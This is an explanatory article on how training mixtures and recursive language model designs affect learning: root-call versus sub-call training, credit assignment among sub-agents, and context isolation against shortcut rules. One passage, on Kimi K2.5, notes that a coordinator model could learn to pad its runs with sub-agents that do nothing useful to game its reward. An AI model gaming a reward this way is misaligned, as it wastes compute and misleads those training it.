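Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) show in *Shift is Good* that a mismatch, which has looked harmful so far, can be an advantage even when practice on one kind of question does nothing for the others. Suppose 90% of an exam is on European history and 10% on Chinese history, both equally hard, and the error in each subject is inversely proportional to the hours spent on it. The best plan is to spend 75% of the time on European history and 25% on Chinese history, which gives 20% less error than splitting the time 90 to 10.

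The reason is diminishing returns. With a 90–10 split, the student has studied so little Chinese history that moving one hour from European to Chinese history gains about nine times as much as it loses.

The same reasoning gives a rule for skills that differ in how quickly a model learns them. Let p be a skill's share of the test and A/n its error after n training examples, so that a larger A means slower learning. The share of training that minimises the total error is proportional to

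√(p × A).

Take a common skill with p = 0.9 and A = 1, and a rare skill with p = 0.1 and A = 9. Both square roots are √0.9, so each skill should get half of the training. With 1,000 examples, the errors are:

| Training mix | Common skill | Rare skill | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% common, 10% rare (as in the test) | 0.11% | 9.0% | 1.00% |
| 50% common, 50% rare | 0.20% | 1.8% | 0.36% |

The rare skill makes up a tenth of the test but should get half of the practice, even though this almost doubles the error on the common skill.

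Medvedev and colleagues prove that, with three or more independent skills, some mismatch is better than an exact match in almost every case, but the benefit can be small. If error in the history example fell with the square root of the study time, the best split would be about 81 to 19 and would save less than 6% of the time. Choosing the mix also requires a rough idea of how quickly the model learns each skill. The rule assumes that skills don't compete for space in the model, but they did in the experiments with invented biographies.

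If the test consists only of root questions, p is zero for every sub-question, and the rule gives sub-questions no training. Diminishing returns alone therefore can't justify training on sub-questions. That training has to improve the answers to root questions, either through generalisation or because the root questions use the same skills.

Medvedev and colleagues tested the case of shared skills with a small language model. They invented 100,000 functions, each of which turns one digit into another, and asked the model to apply 10 to 50 of them in a row. The most common function came up about 30,000 times as often as the thousandth most common. They trained one version of the model only on problems like those in the test. For the other, they replaced 30% of these problems with exercises on single functions, with every function equally likely to appear. The second version needed about 2.5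 times fewer examples to learn the task.

Single-skill practice helped here, although it had failed in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by He and colleagues. The model still spent 70% of its training on whole problems, which taught it to combine functions. The exercises covered rare functions that those problems seldom included, and one unknown function is enough to make the model get a chain of 50 wrong.

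Samples from another distribution can also be more informative about the target than the same number of samples from the target itself. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) analyses a form of regression, a method for fitting a formula to data, and identifies cases in which this happens because the shifted distribution gives more weight to fine-grained patterns that target samples barely reveal. If the shifted distribution gives those patterns less weight, its samples improve the rate of learning only when they greatly outnumber the target samples.

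## Language models that call themselves: training the root call or the sub-calls

In the controlled experiments, a program decided how each problem split into parts. In a *recursive language model*, the model decides this while answering, by writing code that sends pieces of a long input to further language model calls. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, proposed the design for inputs too long for a model to read at once. Iterated amplification distils the tree of sub-questions into a single call, but a recursive language model still uses the tree after it is deployed. A designer can therefore train the call at the top, the calls below it, or both.

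### One query from start to finish

Suppose someone has a file of 3,000 short questions, one per line, and wants to know how many of them ask about a place. A keyword search won't do, because "Where is Lima?" and "Which city hosted the 1936 Olympics?" have no useful word in common. The system could answer like this:

1. A program stores the file as a variable in a Python session that stays open throughout. The root call receives the user's question, the length of the file, its opening characters and instructions for using the session, but not the file itself.
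2. The root call writes code that prints a few lines. The session runs the code and returns the printed text, shortened if necessary, which shows that there is one question per line.
3. The root call writes a loop that cuts the file into 30 batches of 100 lines. The loop puts the same instruction in front of each batch ("List the questions that ask about a place") and sends each one to a new call.
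4. Each sub-call reads the instruction and its 100 lines and returns a list. The code stores the lists in a variable without showing them to the root call.
5. The root call writes code that counts the entries and prints the total, then submits the total as the answer.

Each turn of the root is a new call to the model, which reads its earlier code and the shortened printouts. Its input therefore looks quite unlike a sub-call's:

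| | Root call | Sub-call |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the request | A person | The model, through its code |
| What it reads | The request, a description of the file, earlier code and printouts | One instruction and one piece of the file |
| What it writes | Code, then a final answer | An answer in ordinary text |
| Turns | Several, with a growing history | One |

This is the simplest version, with one level of sub-calls. With deeper recursion, a sub-call can have its own Python session and act as the root for its piece.

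The method can work without any training. On OOLONG, a test whose answers depend on labelling nearly every line of a long text, GPT-5 scored 44% when it read the text directly. It scored 56% as the root of a recursive system in which a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, answered the sub-calls. On a version that requires comparing pairs of lines, the score rose from 0.1 to 58.

Most calls in such a system are sub-calls. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) ran a Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters on eight sets of long tasks. It averaged 18 root turns and 87 sub-calls per task, so about 83% of its calls were sub-calls. For an older model with 30 billion parameters, the figure was 98%. A random sample of all calls would therefore consist mostly of sub-calls, but both of these research teams trained mostly on root calls.

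### Training only the root call

Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, struggled to run the Python session. To improve it, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab had a much larger Qwen model act as the root on 750 long-document tasks, while Qwen3-8B answered the sub-calls. Of the 2,250 resulting runs, they kept about 1,000, discarding those that scored zero or ended after one turn. They then trained Qwen3-8B to predict the larger model's message at each root turn from the history so far, but did not train it to predict the sub-calls' answers.

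They reasoned that a sub-call resembles the ordinary requests a general-purpose model already handles, and that the hard part is learning to work with the session and to recognise when a sub-call would help. A single run can launch thousands of sub-calls, so leaving them out also kept the training to 48 GPU-hours.

The trained model's scores on four test sets rose by a median of 28.3% in relative terms, so a score of 20 would become about 26. It also finished its runs more than three times as fast. The tests involved code repositories, web research and two kinds of labelling, none of which came from the training set, so what the model learned about acting as a root carried over to other subjects.

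Some of that learning was probably about the session's conventions rather than splitting problems. The larger model made one kind of mistake with the final-answer markers in 16% of its turns and another kind in 13%. The researchers corrected these mistakes with a program before training and report that this made the finished model much better.

Other evidence suggests that choosing how to split a problem is a large part of the difficulty. On a set of long reasoning problems, a recursive system built on GPT-5.2 solved 50.6%. With hints in the prompt about how to split the problems, the same system solved 65.6% without further training.

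### From short inputs to long ones

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find and reproduce particular passages in a long text. The training texts had up to 64,000 tokens and two relevant passages, but the model also improved on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens with eight.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab repeated this with the 30-billion-parameter model on six kinds of task, again training only on what the root wrote. They then tested it on versions of the tasks 2 to 64 times as long as those in training. The recursive system's scores on the long versions rose roughly in step with its scores on the short ones. The same model trained to read the whole input directly often did better on the short versions but improved less on the long ones.

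The root call's input hardly depends on the length of the file, which helps explain the difference. If the file of questions had 30,000 lines instead of 3,000, the root's input would give a larger number for the length but otherwise be much the same. The same loop would make 300 sub-calls of the usual size instead of 30. The researchers call such a task *locally in-distribution*, meaning that every call receives a familiar kind of input even though the task as a whole is new. They use "familiar" loosely, for inputs the model can handle, whether or not it trained on them.

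They also compared the root's code on long tasks with its code from training. The two were often very similar, but similar code did not always succeed. Pi, a coding agent that can also hand work to sub-agents, had trained on short OOLONG texts and learned habits that don't scale to longer ones, such as reading a fixed part of the text or writing out long lists by hand.

Training on one subject also helped with others where the task can be split up in the same way. A model that practised labelling general questions improved at labelling spam, and one that practised matching texts by writing style improved at matching mathematics problems. The benefit was much smaller when the tasks shared no obvious structure. After reinforcement learning on the six short tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model's average on the eight harder test sets rose only from 46.1 to 48.5, and its score on one of them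 fell from 48.4 to 45.5.

The researchers got better results by modeling the training tasks on the test sets. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 separate examples from each test set and had it write artificial tasks that needed the same kind of split but used different material. Training the 27-billion-parameter model to imitate successful runs on these tasks raised its average score to 58.5. The finished model, RLM-27B, made at least one sub-call in 97% of its runs, up from 43%, and took about a third as many turns. This is transfer to new material but not to unknown kinds of problem, because the researchers knew which kinds they were preparing the model for.

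### Do the sub-calls need training?

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab did not train a version on sub-calls, so their results show that root training was enough for a gain but leave open whether sub-call training would have added more. The later work comes closer to testing this by training Pi on both its root and its sub-agents. Pi transferred less well to long inputs than the recursive system with root-only training, but it also launches its sub-agents differently, which could explain the difference.

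RLM-27B's training data included 8,015 root runs and 1,465 sub-agent runs. The sub-agent runs were all for one test set, LongReason, where the score rose from 85.3 to 90.1. Reinforcement learning on the artificial tasks, which by default trained only on the root's output, reached 90.7. A gain of that size therefore did not require training on sub-agent runs, but the two versions differed in too many ways to tell whether that training helped.

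Root-only training affects the sub-calls too. In these experiments, the same parameters produce both the root's code and the sub-calls' answers, so training on one can alter the other. Root training also changes which questions the sub-calls receive. After training on the short tasks, the 30-billion-parameter model made sub-calls in 36% of its runs, down from 50%, while the 27-billion-parameter model increased its average from 87 sub-calls per run to 214. In the formula for the induced distribution, root training changes K even when no sub-call's answer is a training target.

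For three of the test sets, the researchers replaced the sub-calls in training with prepared correct answers, which took much less compute than running them. But a root that receives only correct answers isn't trained to detect wrong ones. The results were also uneven. RLM-27B gained 18.1 points on one of these sets, 1.7 on another and 0.1 on the third, though it needed far fewer turns on the third.

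Learning to delegate helps a model only if the copy it calls can do the work. The researchers picked 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and joined them in chains of four, where each answer unlocked the next task. RLM-27B normally worked through a chain in one session and completed 55% of the chains. They then trained it to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself, which raised its completion rate to 77%. The same extra training lowered the original model's completion rate from 19% to 10%, because that model had solved the single tasks only 58% of the time and its fresh copies often failed.

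### Who gets the reward

Training both the root and the sub-calls by reinforcement learning raises the problem of *credit assignment*, which means working out which calls deserve the reward for the final answer. Suppose that each of the 30 sub-calls in the example is right 98% of the time, and that the total is correct only if all of them are. The total is then correct 55% of the time. If every call receives the reward for the total, a correct sub-call still gets no reward in 44% of cases, because at least one of the other 29 is wrong. With several hundred sub-calls, the total would almost never be right, and the reward would provide almost no signal for training them.

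The opposite error occurs when the final answer doesn't depend on every part. If the user asked only whether places were the most common topic, a sub-call could mislabel a dozen lines and still receive the full reward.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, avoided the problem by keeping the sub-agents fixed. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report on a model of that name, describes a coordinating model that creates sub-agents and gives them tasks to carry out in parallel. Reinforcement learning updates only the coordinator, while the sub-agents' parameters stay frozen. The report gives two reasons for this design, which are that credit is ambiguous and that training everything together is unstable. According to the Prompt Engineering Guide, the sub-agents are copies saved at an earlier stage of training, and the coordinator's training treats their work as observations, much like web search results.

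Freezing the sub-agents also removes one source of auto-induced distributional shift. The coordinator still changes which questions it asks, but a given question keeps getting the same kind of answer. But training then can't correct a sub-agent's mistakes in the sub-agent itself. The coordinator can only learn to ask differently, much as a decomposer learns to suit a fixed answerer.

A coordinator could also learn to create sub-agents that achieve nothing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how Kimi's training separates real parallel progress from runs padded with unnecessary work, and penalises the padding. The system can run up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps, so padding would use a lot of compute.

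In Recursive Agent Optimization, by contrast, Gandhi and colleagues trained every copy of the model. On their crafting task, rewarding each copy for its own sub-task worked better than giving every copy the root's reward. But separate rewards need a reliable way to score each sub-task. A program can check whether a copy has crafted the right item, but usually not whether a sub-call has summarised a contract well.

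| Approach | What training updates | What each call's reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive language models, reinforcement learning | One shared model, using only the root's output | The root's final answer |
| Kimi K2.5 | The coordinator, with frozen sub-agents | The coordinator's result and its use of parallel work |
| Recursive Agent Optimization | One shared model, using the output of every copy | Each copy's own sub-task |

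No published results compare all three approaches on the same tasks with the same model. Root-only and frozen training seem sensible when the model can already answer the sub-questions. When it can't, some training has to include the sub-calls.

### Showing the model only the current sub-problem

Credit assignment is not a problem if a program can write out every correct step. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) trained on such complete solutions, with every call in the tree contributing examples. Each call starts with only its sub-problem in context and returns only its answer to the call above. They call this *context isolation*.

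The researchers tested recursion on a 4×4 Go board, where the model had to decide whether the player to move could force a win. They used a solver to generate the full search for each training position, then trained networks of the same size on those searches in different formats. On positions that needed longer searches than any in training, the recursive network exactly reproduced the solver's search 38.5% of the time. The rate was 1.0% for a network that read the whole search as one text and 5.6% for one that could erase old steps and keep summaries.

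Scoring only the final answers would have hidden most of the difference between the networks. On new positions like those in training, all three gave the right result at least 96% of the time, but with only two possible results, it is easy to be right for the wrong reasons. When the researchers also required a valid proof, the recursive network still scored 96.9%, while the network that read everything fell to 81.6%.

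Strict isolation can also remove information that a sub-problem needs. In a second experiment, which used logic puzzles, Yang, Srebro and Li therefore put the original puzzle at the start of every call. They also kept each sub-question in the text of the call that generated it, so that the model could match the returned answer to its question. The trained model solved 95% of medium puzzles and 64% of hard ones, a level it hadn't trained on. Guessing would give 50%, so the training transferred to hard puzzles only to a limited extent.

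*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, the later work by Yang and colleagues that compared the two formats on nested arithmetic, examines whether isolation changes what a model learns, apart from keeping its input short. Take the problem add(sum_of_squares(2, 3), double(4)), where the network keeps only the last digit of every result. The call for the sum of squares makes sub-calls for 2² and 3², which return 4 and 9. These add up to 13, so the call returns 3. The call for double(4) returns 8, and 3 + 8 is 11, so the final answer is 1. The written-out working, or *trace*, has 100 tokens. One network trains on this trace as a single text. The other trains on the same steps cut into 11 pieces, and the piece for 3² contains only that sub-problem, not the 4 that came before.

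On new problems of the same kind, isolation is only a modest advantage. Yang and colleagues use a standard result about learners that pick the simplest rule consistent with their data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of such a rule is at most

(b × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where b is the number of bits needed to write the rule down and n is the number of training examples. They prove that a network reading the whole trace can find the current sub-problem in it and then apply the isolated network's rule, which makes the rule longer by no more than roughly a constant factor. If that factor is 2, doubling the training data makes up for it. In their experiments, the isolated network did learn from fewer examples, but the other caught up.

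The results were very different when they trained on traces of up to 595 tokens and tested on longer ones:

| Length of trace, relative to the training limit | Network that reads the whole trace | Network that reads only the sub-problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5–2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3–5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

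A random digit would be right about 10% of the time, so the first network's 14.2% is little better than chance. Longer problems consist largely of the same small sub-problems, and the isolated network receives those in their usual form. Its accuracy drops in the last row partly because some of the sub-problems are longer than any in training. Without those cases, it scores 85.0%.

This table makes the case for isolation look stronger than it is. Both networks learn separate parameters for each position in their input, and the network that reads everything never trained on positions far beyond the limit. It could fail on long traces for that reason even if it had learned the right rule. For the isolated network, position numbering restarts with each sub-problem, so it mostly avoids unfamiliar positions. A different way of representing position might narrow the gap. The tests with planted shortcuts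 are better evidence about which rule each network learned, because they don't depend on longer traces.

### Right inside the trace, wrong alone

A model can answer a sub-problem correctly within a trace and get the same sub-problem wrong on its own. Suppose the training traces contain questions such as square(4), and the right answer always happens to be the last number written before the question. So a 6 comes just before square(4), and a 9 just before square(3). Two rules fit the data:

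- Copy the last number before the question.
- Square the number in the question and keep the last digit.

The copying rule is simpler, so a learner biased toward simple rules will learn it. It fails when square(4) appears alone, with no earlier number to copy.

Yang and colleagues prove that such a failure must occur whenever the rule about the whole trace is simpler than any rule that fits the data from the sub-problem alone. If the simpler rule answered every training sub-problem correctly in isolation, it would also be a rule that fits the data from the sub-problem alone. It would then be simpler than the simplest such rule, which is impossible.

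The proof guarantees only one failure, so it doesn't show how common failures are. It also depends on the simplicity gap, which, according to a footnote, can't occur if the training set also includes the isolated sub-problems. Any rule that fits all the data must then answer those sub-problems correctly in isolation, which rules out the copying rule. Training on the separate sub-problems as well may therefore be an easy remedy for a model that has to read whole traces, but the experiments don't test it.

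Even with the isolated sub-problems added, the learner could still choose a shortcut, such as a mixed rule that copies the preceding number if there is one and otherwise squares. This rule fits both the traces and the isolated questions, but gives 7 for square(4) in a new trace where the preceding number is 7. A model that reads the whole trace also has to work out which part of it is the current question, so the correct rule is more complex than plain squaring. Yang and colleagues construct a case, without the gap, in which this added complexity makes a wrong rule the simplest one available.

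The researchers planted six different shortcuts in the arithmetic data, including the one in which a number from deep in the working always equalled the final answer. Another shortcut used only the answer's position. The question was whether a sum was even, and in training the answer was "yes" exactly when its position in the trace had a particular parity (odd or even). When the researchers reversed this pattern, the network that read the whole trace got 9.7% right and followed the old pattern in the other 90.3% of cases. The isolated network got 99.7% right, because it never saw where its sub-problem was in the trace. Across all six shortcuts, the network that read the whole trace scored between 0.3% and 14.7% when the shortcut no longer held, and the isolated network scored between 86.0% and 99.7%.

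Isolation protects only against shortcuts that rely on information outside the sub-problem. The researchers left out designs in which the isolated network could work out the misleading number from its own input, because it could then learn the same shortcut. They also left out designs in which the isolated network could fail because the sub-problem didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Questions in ordinary language often have both problems.

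The theorem's guarantee covers only sub-problems seen in training. This limit matters little in single-digit arithmetic, where the same few sub-problems recur. But a recursive language model that splits up a new file may give its sub-calls text that was never in any training set, and if it was trained only on the root's output, none of its recursive training examples were sub-calls. Its sub-answers depend on what it had already learned from ordinary text, which the theorem doesn't cover.
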